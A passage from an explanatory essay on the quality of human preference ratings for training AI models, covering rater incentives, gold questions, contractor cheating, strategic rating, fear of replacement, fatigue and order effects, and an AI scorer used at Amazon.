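Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The company (the principal) wants careful work from a rater (the agent) but can't see how much care she takes. If she only considers her own income, careful work pays when

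chance of detection × penalty > cost of care

Suppose an outside specialist who can earn $60 an hour needs six minutes to compare two replies properly. Guessing takes almost no time, so rating carefully costs her $6 in lost earnings per item. If the bank checks 5% of items and recognizes every guess it checks, the penalty for a detected guess has to exceed $6 / 0.05, or $120, to make guessing unprofitable.

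Real checks catch fewer guesses because someone who picks between two replies at random agrees with the checker half the time. The chance of detection falls to 2.5%, so the penalty has to exceed $240. Careful raters also fail some checks. If a careful rater matches the checker 77.5% of the time, as the HealthBench physicians matched each other, she fails 22.5% of checks, while a guesser fails 50%. Raters gain from being careful only through the difference between those rates, so the penalty has to exceed $6 / (0.05 × 0.275), or about $436. The careful rater would then lose an average of almost $5 per item to penalties she didn't deserve, and she would do better to leave unless the bank raised her pay to cover the loss.

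Companies usually punish careless rating by withholding a bonus or ending the contract, and none would fine a rater $436 over one comparison. If a rater stands to lose $2,000 in future earnings, a 0.3% chance of detection per item is enough to make care worthwhile. The threat is much weaker for a rater with other options, such as a specialist who can find another $60-an-hour contract the next day.

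### How many items a company has to check

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who reads some share of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. It calculates how many items an expert has to recheck to distinguish a fully careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four public datasets, the expert has to recheck 100 to 500 items, because most of the pairs are so close that careful people often disagree about them. The fourth requires far fewer, because one reply is usually clearly better. These figures are optimistic because they assume the checker knows how the whole population would vote on each pair. Liu and colleagues point out that a company with the budget for so much expert checking could have the experts do the rating instead.

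Careless rating is harder to detect in a small dataset. If a company tunes a model on 200 ratings, 40 from each of five employees, it could recheck all of one employee's ratings and still not know whether she was careful, unless most of the pairs had one clearly better response.

The paper's alternative is to give the rater some items twice. Let η be the share of items she treats carefully, and δ the chance that she falls back on a coin toss even when she is careful. Her two answers then match with probability

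1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats her answer 95% of the time, while one who guesses on a fifth of the items repeats it 86% of the time. This method needs no expert and doesn't penalize a rater for having unusual opinions. But it only catches carelessness that makes answers random. A rater who always picks the longer reply without reading either one will give the same answers every time, and so will a rater who wants to please her manager.

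In the second half of the paper, Liu and colleagues study how a company should pay raters after checking their work. Under a binary contract, a rater gets a bonus if her measured quality passes a threshold. Under a linear contract, her pay rises steadily with her measured quality. They compare both with an ideal in which the company can see effort directly. With n checked items, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract, and they prove that no contract can make it shrink faster. Under a binary contract, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall to a quarter under a linear contract but only to about 44% under a binary one. The binary contract does worse because more precise checks let a rater reduce her effort until she is only just above the threshold.

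### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a company mixes into raters' ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two requirements for gold questions from a similar model in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). The question should look like all the others, and its answer should be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to a close question isn't evidence of carelessness.

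The researchers tested the second requirement on 90 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each person was asked to pick the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold questions right. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like ordinary items. For the other 45, a note identified them as attention checks and gave the answer.

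| Gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven items, raters who passed | Accuracy, raters who failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Labeled as a check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The disguised questions separated better raters from worse ones slightly more sharply. One item out of seven is worth 14 points, so even the larger difference is less than one item per person. The researchers offered everyone the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

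The paper recommends drawing gold questions from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggests that experts then filter them. The bank shouldn't skip the filtering, because a reward model trained on crowd ratings could be highly confident that a promise of money tonight makes the better reply, and a handler who knew the promise was false would fail the question. Even well-chosen gold questions have obvious answers, so they can't test a handler's judgment on the difficult complaints for which the bank wanted an expert.

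Some companies may instead check raters against each other, which rewards conformity. In the earlier example, 62% of the bank's ratings favored the warm reply. If the bank paid a bonus for matching a randomly chosen rating, a compliance officer who preferred the plain reply would earn the bonus 38% of the time by voting honestly and 62% of the time by voting for the warm reply.

### Contractors who let AI do the work

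The usual penalty for outside raters who cheat is dismissal. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article by Cox (2026) for the technology site 404 Media, reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects were dismissed for using AI to do their work. One who admitted using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost." Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI companies. Mercor says its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

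Some contractors review the work of others and look for signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion. They may not use AI-detection software, which is considered unreliable on OpenAI's projects. They must also keep their reasons for suspicion secret so that the people they review don't learn what to hide. In terms of the principal–agent condition, AI makes it easier to produce work that looks careful, and secrecy helps maintain the chance of detection.

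These methods work best on written feedback. A choice between A and B has no style, so a reviewer can't tell whether a rater made it herself or copied it from a chatbot. A bank that pays an outside expert for comparisons could receive a language model's preferences without noticing.

Cox's evidence, from a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, shows that this happens but not how often. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught out of a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate.

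Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to the more harmful practice of either choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, which is reasonable for a large developer. Suppose honest raters pick the better reply 90% of the time and one saboteur among 200 raters picks it 10% of the time. The better reply still wins 89.6% of comparisons. In a team of five, one saboteur would reduce that figure to 74% and more than halve the Bradley–Terry gap between the replies, from 2.20 to 1.05.

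### Low pay and short deadlines

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the American union Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes the conditions in which many outside raters work. It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% received any pay for that time. Someone who worked 29 hours at the median rate and waited another eight without pay would earn less than $12 per hour at the computer.

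Many tasks also came with an estimated completion time, and more than half of the workers who were given estimates felt that these were often too short for accurate work. A short estimate can reverse the incentive to be careful. If a task needs ten minutes and the vendor expects six, a rational worker will hurry, even under threat of dismissal for careless work, because the vendor can see every overrun but checks only a few answers.

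Some 87% of respondents also said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A bonus may increase a rater's effort, but it can't make up for missing knowledge.

The union represents some of these workers and campaigns for them, and dissatisfied people may have been more willing to answer, so the percentages are a poor estimate for the whole industry. The problem with deadlines doesn't depend on the exact percentages, though, and a company can avoid it by asking its vendor how long raters have for each item.

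### A salary doesn't pay for extra work

Employees differ in how much reason they have to rate honestly, though managers may assume that their own staff have no reason to rate badly. Not all employees gain by rushing, since some draw the same salary however many items they rate. Only some will use the finished tool and so want it to work. Employees also differ in whether they share the company's goals, can speak freely, and have anything to fear from a good model.

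An employee on a fixed salary earns nothing extra by rushing through 50 items an hour. But she also risks little by rushing, since few managers would dismiss a good complaint handler over some careless ratings. She still has a reason to rush, because unanswered complaints pile up while she rates.

Google offered its staff very little for such work in 2023, when it was preparing its chatbot Bard for release. Goodwin's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai asked employees to spend two to four hours each on improving it. The company told them to rewrite bad answers on topics they understood well, and to give a thumbs-down to answers that offered legal, medical or financial advice. According to 9to5Google's *Google asking employees to help train Bard by rewriting wrong answers*, employees who wrote corrections would get a badge on their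 internal profiles, and the top ten contributors in one division could give feedback directly to Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search. TechRadar complained in *Google CEO enlists entire company to chat up Bard AI* that Google was effectively forcing people to take the time out of their own work schedules.

A badge of this kind rewards employees for taking part, as did the contest in which Databricks had its employees write examples for its Dolly model. The badge gives them no reason to spend another ten minutes checking a correction. A prize for top contributors could even discourage such checks if the company ranks people by the number of corrections. The bank could avoid this by giving its handlers time to rate during their normal hours and reducing their complaint quotas to match.

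### Employees who want the tool to work

Staff sometimes help an AI project eagerly. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran (2024) studied AI developers at a large fashion company for four years. In one project, the ten allocators who decide how much stock each store receives kept asking about progress and gave the developers pointed suggestions. The other project concerned staff schedules, which store managers draw up alongside many other duties. The developers chose nine managers to interview but reached only five, who seemed distracted. On one visit, the developers waited almost half an hour and then met only an assistant manager.

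Narayanan and colleagues partly attribute the difference to how central each task was to the job. The tool's quality would affect the allocators' daily work, while scheduling was a minor chore for the store managers. This supports the assumption that employees want a useful tool, but only when the tool affects work they care about.

The allocators' boss also told them to make time for the developers, but nobody could give that instruction to all the store managers, who worked under 36 district managers. The study therefore can't separate the effect of personal interest from that of a direct order. It also concerned interviews and observation, which are harder to do carelessly than a quick choice between two replies.

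A handler at the bank may wait a while to benefit from rating carefully. Forty careful ratings at six minutes each take four hours. If she stays in the job and the tuned model saves her ten minutes a week, she recovers that time after 24 weeks.

### Department targets

Employees' goals differed at the same fashion company. Its finance managers wanted to limit payroll costs relative to sales, so they gave store managers a spreadsheet model that calculated how many hours they could schedule. One store manager admitted to entering a random number and adjusting it until the payroll figure reached the 5% target. Another showed the developers a week in which she had scheduled 2,116 hours, above the model's limit of 1,814. Store managers wanted to give their most experienced staff full hours to keep them motivated. District managers wanted staffing to follow customer traffic, and they worried most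 about stores scheduling too many workers at quiet times.

These people manipulated or ignored a spreadsheet rather than rating AI replies, but if the company asked them to compare schedules written by an AI system, they would have the same reasons to favor some over others. Their ratings might also be sincere. A store manager may really think that full hours make a better schedule, even though finance disagrees. She has an incentive conflict only if she marks down a schedule she considers good because it would hurt her numbers.

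The bank's warm, plain and clumsy replies show how such strategic rating could work. The six support staff preferred the warm reply, but the plain one won with a Borda count of 0.70 to 0.60. If three of the support staff pretend to prefer the clumsy reply to the plain one, the plain reply's count drops to 0.55 and the warm reply wins. The bank could catch this lie by using the plain and clumsy replies as a gold question, because that pair has the clearest answer.

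A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the resulting model arbitrarily bad. In the example behind the proof, a rater who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by overstating how much she cares about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, including her.

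That rater has to know how the training method combines ratings, and few complaint handlers do. Exaggerating a score doesn't require that knowledge. If the bank averages scores from 1 to 5, anyone can see that a 1 hurts a disliked reply more than a 3 does. A vote between only two replies is safer in this respect, because a rater who votes against her favorite can only hurt its chances.

### Ratings that managers can see

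Employees may also hold back an honest opinion because of who will see it. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. Clicking on a reply is far less conspicuous than speaking up in a meeting, but a bank that stores a name with every rating can list the employees who repeatedly preferred replies that admit fault after a manager had advised against such replies. A complaint handler who expects her manager to read that list has a reason to follow the guideline even on complaints where she thinks it is wrong.

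The bank still needs to know which ratings came from the same person, since it can't otherwise detect groups of raters who disagree or a rater whose standard changes. It could replace names with codes and have someone outside the handlers' chain of command keep the list that matches them. Codes protect raters less well in a small team. If one colleague rates all the bereavement complaints, everyone will know whose ratings those are.

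Employers can also collect data about work without asking employees for their judgment. Caixin Global (2026) reported in May that Meta had begun recording employees' mouse clicks, keyboard input and screen contents to train AI agents, with no way to opt out. The program coincided with layoffs and raised fears that the agents would replace the people they learned from.

### Fear of replacement and withheld knowledge

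*Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor's column in The Straits Times, compares today's employers with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who sent managers into early 20th-century factories with stopwatches to record what workers knew. O'Connor argues that companies can't extract professional judgment this way and need employees' consent and active help. Employees might gain better tools, more interesting work and higher pay. They might also lose their jobs, or keep them with less freedom in how they do them. She concludes that experienced workers will have more bargaining power than they expect, and that companies whose staff distrust them will struggle.

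Meta's program is a partial counterexample, because software can now do much of what Taylor's managers did. But click logs often leave out why a person did something. A log might show that the complaint handler opened the payment record and then rejected a draft, but not that she rejected it because of the promise of money tonight.

At Bridgewater, the investors' written instructions, along with some reframing of the tasks, made general models much more accurate, although O'Connor also cites the company as a case in which better prompts didn't work. Tuning improved accuracy further, but experts who can put much of their judgment into words have less bargaining power once they have done so.

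Outside professionals can at least sell their knowledge at an agreed price. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article by Lora Kelley published in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, to help make their own and their colleagues' jobs obsolete. An employee who rates replies for her own company usually gets no separate payment, and she puts at risk what may be her only job.

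Some employees have looked for ways to resist. In June, Caixin Global (2026) reported on a Chinese tool called anti-distillation.skill, which replaces the important insights in a work document with "correct but useless nonsense" while the employee keeps the real version. Posts about it drew over four million views. Its creator, identified as Deng in China Daily's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, said companies were distilling their workers into replaceable components. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that workers were also withholding knowledge from colleagues because they feared companies would use it to train AI.

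Experts can withhold knowledge more easily in writing than in a comparison. A handler can write "check that the fee is correct" and leave out that she always rings the payments team first, and the advice will still look complete. To hide the same knowledge in a rating, she has to choose a reply she knows is worse. Companies that ask experts for written examples, critiques and rubrics therefore rely more on their goodwill than companies that only ask experts to choose between two replies.

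The evidence for withholding is a mixture of behavior, beliefs and predictions.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior that researchers observed | Allocators gave developers detailed help with a tool for their main task | Whether they would do so when they expected layoffs |
| Behavior that people admitted | A contractor deliberately chose the worst replies | How many others do this |
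| Interest in a tool | Over four million views for anti-distillation.skill | How many people used it on documents for their employer |
| Belief about one's own work | 36% of the union report's respondents thought they were training AI to replace their own jobs | Whether they worked less carefully as a result |

People often keep working on a project they expect to harm them. The 36% in the last row were still doing data work when they answered the survey, perhaps because they needed the money. The fashion company's allocators also kept working on their project, although fear of replacement should have made them the company's least cooperative group, since the tool concerned the core of their job. One of them told the developers that the company wouldn't need allocators if it had perfect sales forecasts, but that it didn't have them. Experts in such jobs may feel less secure now that models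 have improved.

Opinion writers tend to treat it as obvious that workers who fear being replaced will hold back information or help. Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, argues that workers may hide how much faster AI makes them if speed makes them look replaceable. Swanback, in *Employees Won't Embrace AI While Leaders Keep Them Guessing*, asks why an employee would willingly help build something that could make her redundant. The article cites a Pew survey from September 2026 in which people in 34 of 37 countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Fear of replacement is a plausible motive, but the survey measured expectations about the economy and didn't ask what people do when their employer asks for their help.

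None of this evidence shows how much fear affects preference ratings. A company could find out by having handlers rate the same complaints before and after it guarantees their jobs for two years, and comparing their ratings with those of a group that gets no guarantee. Swanback advises companies to tell employees honestly what they know and don't know about the employees' future, since a promise that no job will change would be false. This may well improve trust, but if the bank plans to cut half its handlers, telling them so will also give them a better reason to withhold what they know.

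### Careless experts or badly designed work

Developers who receive low-quality ratings often blame the raters. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 AI developers whose projects served places with few resources and relied on domain experts, such as farmers and radiologists, to collect data. The developers gave these experts repetitive, standardized tasks. When the data turned out badly, they described the experts as corrupt, lazy or non-compliant and tried to improve the data by disciplining them.

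Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan reply that the developers had deskilled the experts by using people with broad knowledge as data collectors. They want developers to treat domain experts as full technical partners who help create both the dataset and the model. *What Makes An Expert?*, a review of 112 machine-learning publications, similarly finds that developers tend to use experts for annotation and other ways of extracting textbook knowledge. In *Rethinking rigor, knowledge hierarchies, and deskilled data collectors*, McLellan and Eyre argue that similar deskilling worsens the data in agricultural research, where distant scientists design household surveys to require as little skill as possible from the field officers who carry them out.

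Interviews with developers show how developers explain bad data, but they can't establish whether the experts were careless. Some may have been. But other studies support the reply. The physicians who labeled mammograms without the patient's earlier images were following the developers' procedure, and more discipline would not have given them the missing images. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the teaching experts who found it tedious to rate whole conversations had already helped refine the criteria.

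Under the principal–agent condition, a company can encourage careful rating either through discipline, which raises the chance of detection or the penalty, or through better design, which lowers the cost of care. Suppose the specialist needs six minutes per item mainly because she has to look up each payment record in a separate system. If the rating screen shows the record and cuts her time to two minutes, care costs her $2, and the penalty needed with perfect detection on 5% of items falls from $120 to $40. A company unsure whether its raters are careless could make this change for half of them and see whether their ratings improve before it disciplines anyone.

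## Fatigue and attention over a rating session

A rater who knows the field and has every reason to be honest may still rate differently at the end of an afternoon than at the start. Suppose the bank's handlers each compare 40 pairs of replies in one sitting. If they pick the better reply 90% of the time on the first 30 pairs and guess on the last ten, their overall accuracy drops to 80%. This reduces the Bradley–Terry gap between the better and worse replies from 2.20 to 1.39.

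### Five reasons for a change

A change in ratings over a session can have causes other than fatigue, so managers who assume fatigue may choose a remedy that doesn't help.

| Cause | At the bank | Likely trace in the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | A handler has been working for seven hours | Errors on items with known answers increase with hours worked and decrease after rest |
| Boredom | Her last 20 complaints all concerned overdraft fees | Answers become faster and more alike, then recover when the subject changes |
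| Drift in standards | She now accepts "within five working days" as precise enough | She rates an old item differently, and still does so the next morning |
| Order effects | She has just read a very rude reply, so the next one seems polite | Her rating depends on the previous item, at any hour |
| Distress | Several complaints in a row described a death in the family | Her choices shift after upsetting material, perhaps for days, and colleagues who read the same material shift the same way |

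A rater who speeds up may be tired, bored or just practiced, so a company needs more than rating times to tell which.

### Crowd workers at Bing

*The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of these effects. It draws on hundreds of millions of labels from hundreds of thousands of crowd workers paid to grade search results for Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Its analysis of the effects of time used several hundred thousand grades of web pages, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The workers who gave these grades had passed a test, faced regular audits and earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

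| Factor | Associated change |
|---|---|
| Hour of the day | From 3.79 points below average to 2.71 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.02 points below average to 1.22 above |
| Time in a session | Scores rise by 1.09 points an hour |
| Seeing the same website again | Scores rise by 0.5 points each time |
| Different kinds of task in one day | Accuracy on gold questions falls by 0.3% per extra kind |

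Scores were lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. in the worker's own time zone. Over a session, workers usually sped up and gave higher, less varied scores. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired workers found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it, although they admit that their screen may have made the good scores easier to click. Overnight, however, scores fell the longer people worked, so tiredness, if that is the cause, doesn't always make raters more generous.

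The first label in a session also influenced later ones, an effect known as anchoring. Later labels were 47% more likely than usual to be "perfect" if the worker's first label was "perfect", and 9% more likely to be "bad" if it was "bad". The effect was strongest on the second label and disappeared after about ten labels.

Only 28% of workers stuck to one kind of task in a day. Workers who switched more were less accurate, but this doesn't show that switching caused their mistakes. Inattentive people may switch more, and the platform blocks workers who do badly at a task, which forces them to find another.

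These effects are small compared with the differences between raters. A four-hour session would raise scores by about 4.4 points, while a worker at the 75th percentile of generosity gave scores about 13 points higher than one at the 25th. But two versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points, so a shift in the raters could distort a comparison between them. Similarly, a company that has its staff score the old model's replies on a Monday morning and the new model's on a Friday evening could mistake a change in the raters for a change in the model.

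Comparing replies in pairs removes some of this problem, since a rater who grows more generous is more generous to both replies. But people tend to favor whichever option is on the left. Bing showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages of search results that differed only in background color. One was white, and the other was a bright green that made the text hard to read. The green page won 32% of votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced workers comparing ordinary pages, the left side had an advantage of only about 2%.

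This is strong evidence that conditions affect how crowd workers grade search results, but the same numbers may not apply to specialists comparing long chatbot replies.

### Experiments with order and length

Bing's records come from normal work, where many things changed at once, while experiments can isolate a single change. Beck's dissertation on data labeling, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), includes two experimental studies in which people labeled tweets as hateful or offensive. The further they got through the task, the less likely they were to apply either label. The effect was small and could come from tiredness, learning, or getting used to nasty language.

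People also rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful tweet than when it followed a milder one. This contrast effect is the opposite of the one at Bing, where later labels tended to match the first. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed a similar contrast, tending to score texts as less subjective after several very subjective ones in a row. Since the direction of the effect varies from task to task, a company can't correct for order with a fixed formula.

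Some changes in ratings that look like lapses of attention are caused by the screen's design. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that annotators in Beck's first study called 40.0% of tweets offensive when both questions appeared together, but only 33.8% in one of the versions that separated them. If the bank redesigns its rating screen halfway through a project, the ratings may shift even if the handlers are as alert as before.

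### Parole judges and triage nurses

Professionals might be less prone to these effects than crowd workers, or they might be more prone because their decisions are harder. The best-known evidence concerns decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. A 2011 study of Israeli parole boards found that prisoners were much more likely to be released early in the day and just after a meal break. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites the study along with later work in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics and opioids as the day went on. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many.

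Critics of the parole study mostly argued that it overestimated the effect, and an unpublished replication found a weaker one. A deeper problem with studies of this kind is that cases late in the day may differ from early ones, and the difference can be mistaken for fatigue.

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. They studied nurses at a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. In the early afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and take calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had been at work for an average of 6.5 hours and the afternoon nurses for 0.6. If decision fatigue were real, the morning nurses should have fallen back more often on their usual rating for that type of complaint. They should also have rated calls as more urgent,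 which is the safe choice when a nurse doesn't want to ask more questions. The researchers committed to both predictions before they had access to the data.

| Comparison | Odds of choosing the usual rating | Urgency, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | 7% higher (between 6% lower and 20% higher) | 0.05 higher (between 0.00 and 0.10 higher) |
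| Before a break against after it | 9% lower (between 23% lower and 6% higher) | 0.04 lower (between 0.10 lower and 0.02 higher) |

Neither comparison shows a clear effect. Differences by time of day are also easy to mistake for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, but people with minor problems may call less at night, and ordinary clinics are closed then. Some of the variation by hour at Bing could have a similar explanation. Thomas and colleagues controlled for who was working, but the mix of pages waiting for a grade may have changed during the day.

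Andersson and colleagues report that, in each of their four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had one. This overstates the evidence against small effects, because the alternative hypothesis in their calculation allowed for effects of ten points or more on an urgency scale from 0 to 4. If the alternative were that fatigue typically changes urgency by about 0.2 points, the urgency result for the overlapping shifts would not strongly favor either hypothesis. The intervals in the table are more informative, and they make a change of more than about 0.15 points unlikely.

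The study gives good reason to doubt that professional judgment generally deteriorates within a working day, but it doesn't show that a specialist's fortieth comparison is as good as her first. The nurses had a patient on the line, software to guide their questions, and calls that typically lasted under seven minutes. A specialist who compares two long answers about tax law has no one waiting for her and may never learn that she was wrong, so her attention could lapse sooner. The researchers also measured the distribution of the nurses' ratings, not their accuracy. If tired nurses had made more mistakes in both directions, the average urgency rating might have stayed the same.

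### Distress as a hypothesis

Distressing material could also push ratings toward comforting replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate a person over replies that move on to advice. In one illustration, a fifth of all ratings are given under such strain, which makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. A pair that would have split evenly then splits 53 to 47, and the reward gap between the two replies becomes 0.12. Hiring more raters doesn't reduce this gap if they work under the same conditions.

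The paper proposes an audit but has no results yet. The audit would give a model 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and measure how early and how often the replies validate the user's feelings. If the hypothesis is right, the pattern should be strongest for prompts about distress. But the pattern may also appear because a company deliberately trained its model to be warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that their planned pilot, on three versions of one open model, can only show whether the measurements work.

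A direct test would follow individual raters as they read more upsetting material. Outsiders rarely have the records for this, but the bank does, and it could check whether its handlers choose differently on ordinary fee complaints after a run of bereavement cases. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, who see violent and abusive material all day, but much less evidence about people who compare chatbot replies.

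### Long shifts and spare minutes

A crowd worker on a long shift may grade similar items for hours, sometimes in the middle of the night. An employee is more likely to rate in short spells between other duties. She may be less bored by the rating, but she may already be tired when she starts. If the bank measures her session from her first rating at 4 p.m., she appears fresh even though she has been answering complaints since 8 a.m.

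Interruptions could also make anchoring affect a larger share of an employee's ratings than a crowd worker's. If anchoring works as it did at Bing, the first rating in a session has its strongest influence on the rest of the first ten. An employee who rates five replies between phone calls gives all her ratings in that range, while a crowd worker who grades 200 items in a row gives only 5% of hers there.

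No study appears to have compared fatigue in crowd workers and in-house specialists rating the same model replies. Beck notes more generally that systematic comparisons between types of annotator are missing. A company therefore has no good evidence on whether its employees stay more or less attentive than crowd workers.

### Repeated items

The most useful check is again to repeat some items, because the timing of the repeats can help show why a rater's answers change. Suppose a handler rates ten pairs at the start of the afternoon, again at the end, and again the next morning. If her answers change at the end of the afternoon and change back by morning, tiredness or boredom is a likely cause. If the new answers persist, her standard has probably changed.

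One person's repeats give a rough estimate of her consistency. If she gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeated items, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Pooling 100 repeats from five handlers reduces it to about 8 points. The bank should also avoid repeating memorable items, because a handler who recognizes one may copy her earlier answer.

Raters often contradict themselves. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which people who graded search results gave a different label to a near-identical copy of a document 15% to 24% of the time. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 19 people rated the safety of chatbot conversations in two phases. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and the least consistent did so 3,199 times.

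Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how much raters with no real preference affect the final labels in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. In PRISM, a public dataset, some people had scored the same exchange more than once. One scored a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and they attributed 25 of these to raters who had no real preference. That is an interpretation, since careless rating would produce much the same inconsistencies.

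The second dataset, PluriHarms, has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 out of 100 for harm and a reworded version as 0. Across the pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so the filter made the labels stricter but not necessarily more accurate. Some of the link between consistency and severity may arise because a rater who gives nearly everything a 95 has little room to contradict herself, while one who uses the middle of the scale can easily differ from her own earlier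 score by 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

A company that drops inconsistent raters may therefore also drop its lenient ones, so it should check which replies win before and after the filter. *ARTICLE* (2024) argues for self-consistency as a measure of rater quality because it keeps people whose opinions are unusual but stable. However, this measure also keeps a rater who always picks the longer reply.

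Raters' labels can also seem inconsistent because the raters have improved. In *Let's agree to disagree* (2019), two clinical raters whose labels seemed inconsistent had both received further clinical training. A model predicted the consensus better without their labels, but their later labels may have been their best. The company should ask such raters what changed before deleting their labels.

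### Random order, shorter batches and rest

Randomizing the order of pairs is the best supported of the usual remedies. Experiments have shown that earlier items influence later ones, and giving each rater a different order keeps that influence from being the same for everyone. Shuffling also spreads out the errors that tired raters make. Suppose the bank's file is sorted by product, and the last ten pairs contain all the mortgage complaints. If the handlers guess on those pairs, the model learns nothing about mortgages. In a shuffled file, every product loses a little accuracy instead.

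Shuffling doesn't remove order effects, and it may make raters disagree more because they will have seen different items before rating the same one. It can also conflict with active learning, which picks the items the model would learn most from. For comparisons, the bank should show each reply on the left 50% of the time, as Thomas and colleagues recommend.

The evidence for shorter batches is weaker. Thomas and colleagues suggest capping the number of items per session or day. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) gave annotators recordings in groups of ten, with gold items and repeats mixed in, and allowed each person at most 30 groups per batch of work. Neither team tested whether a cap improves the labels. At Bing's rate of drift, ending a session an hour earlier would avoid a change of about one point in 100. Very short batches could be worse if anchoring is strong,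 though the bank could start each one with a few warm-up items and discard those ratings.

The nurses decided much the same way before and after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, while the parole boards seemed to recover after a meal. The nurse study has the better design, so a company shouldn't count on breaks to improve its ratings. Raters may still need breaks for their own sake, particularly after distressing material. Andersson and colleagues similarly distinguish how tired people feel from how they decide.

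### Amazon's engineers and an AI scorer

A company can also ask its specialists to rate less. Amazon did this in a project for its European warehouse design team, whose chatbot answered engineers' questions about design documents. In a pilot, the engineers gave the chatbot 118 ratings from 1 to 5, and 53 were negative. Because specialists' time was scarce, Amazon had Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, score the chatbot's answers from 0 to 5 by how well they matched a reference answer.

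Claude 2 scored 60 of the answers to 274 validation questions (21.9%) below 3. Amazon then trained a reward model on human and AI feedback and ran reinforcement learning against it. Afterward, 14.5% of the answers scored below 3, about 20 fewer than before, and the average score rose from 3.9 to 4.2.

Amazon estimates that the AI scores cut review time by 80% because specialists could sort and filter answers by score. If an answer took six minutes to review, 274 answers would take about 27 hours without the scores and five and a half with them. But Amazon doesn't report the hours behind its estimate or how often the specialists agreed with Claude 2. It also didn't measure whether they judged more accurately when they had less to read, and its evidence that the chatbot improved comes from AI scores rather than new ratings from engineers.

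In Amazon's examples, Claude 2 gave one answer a 4.5 and praised it for details that appear only in the reference answer. It gave another answer a 3 although the text broke off mid-sentence. Current models would probably avoid both mistakes, but a company can only find out by comparing its scorer's ratings with its specialists' ratings.

Reviewing machine scores also requires attention. In another of Beck's experiments, people corrected fewer errors in suggested labels when they had to supply the right value themselves, and those who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors. Amazon could check whether its specialists miss errors in the AI's scores by having them score a random sample of answers before they see those scores.

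## Shared bias among people who work for the same company

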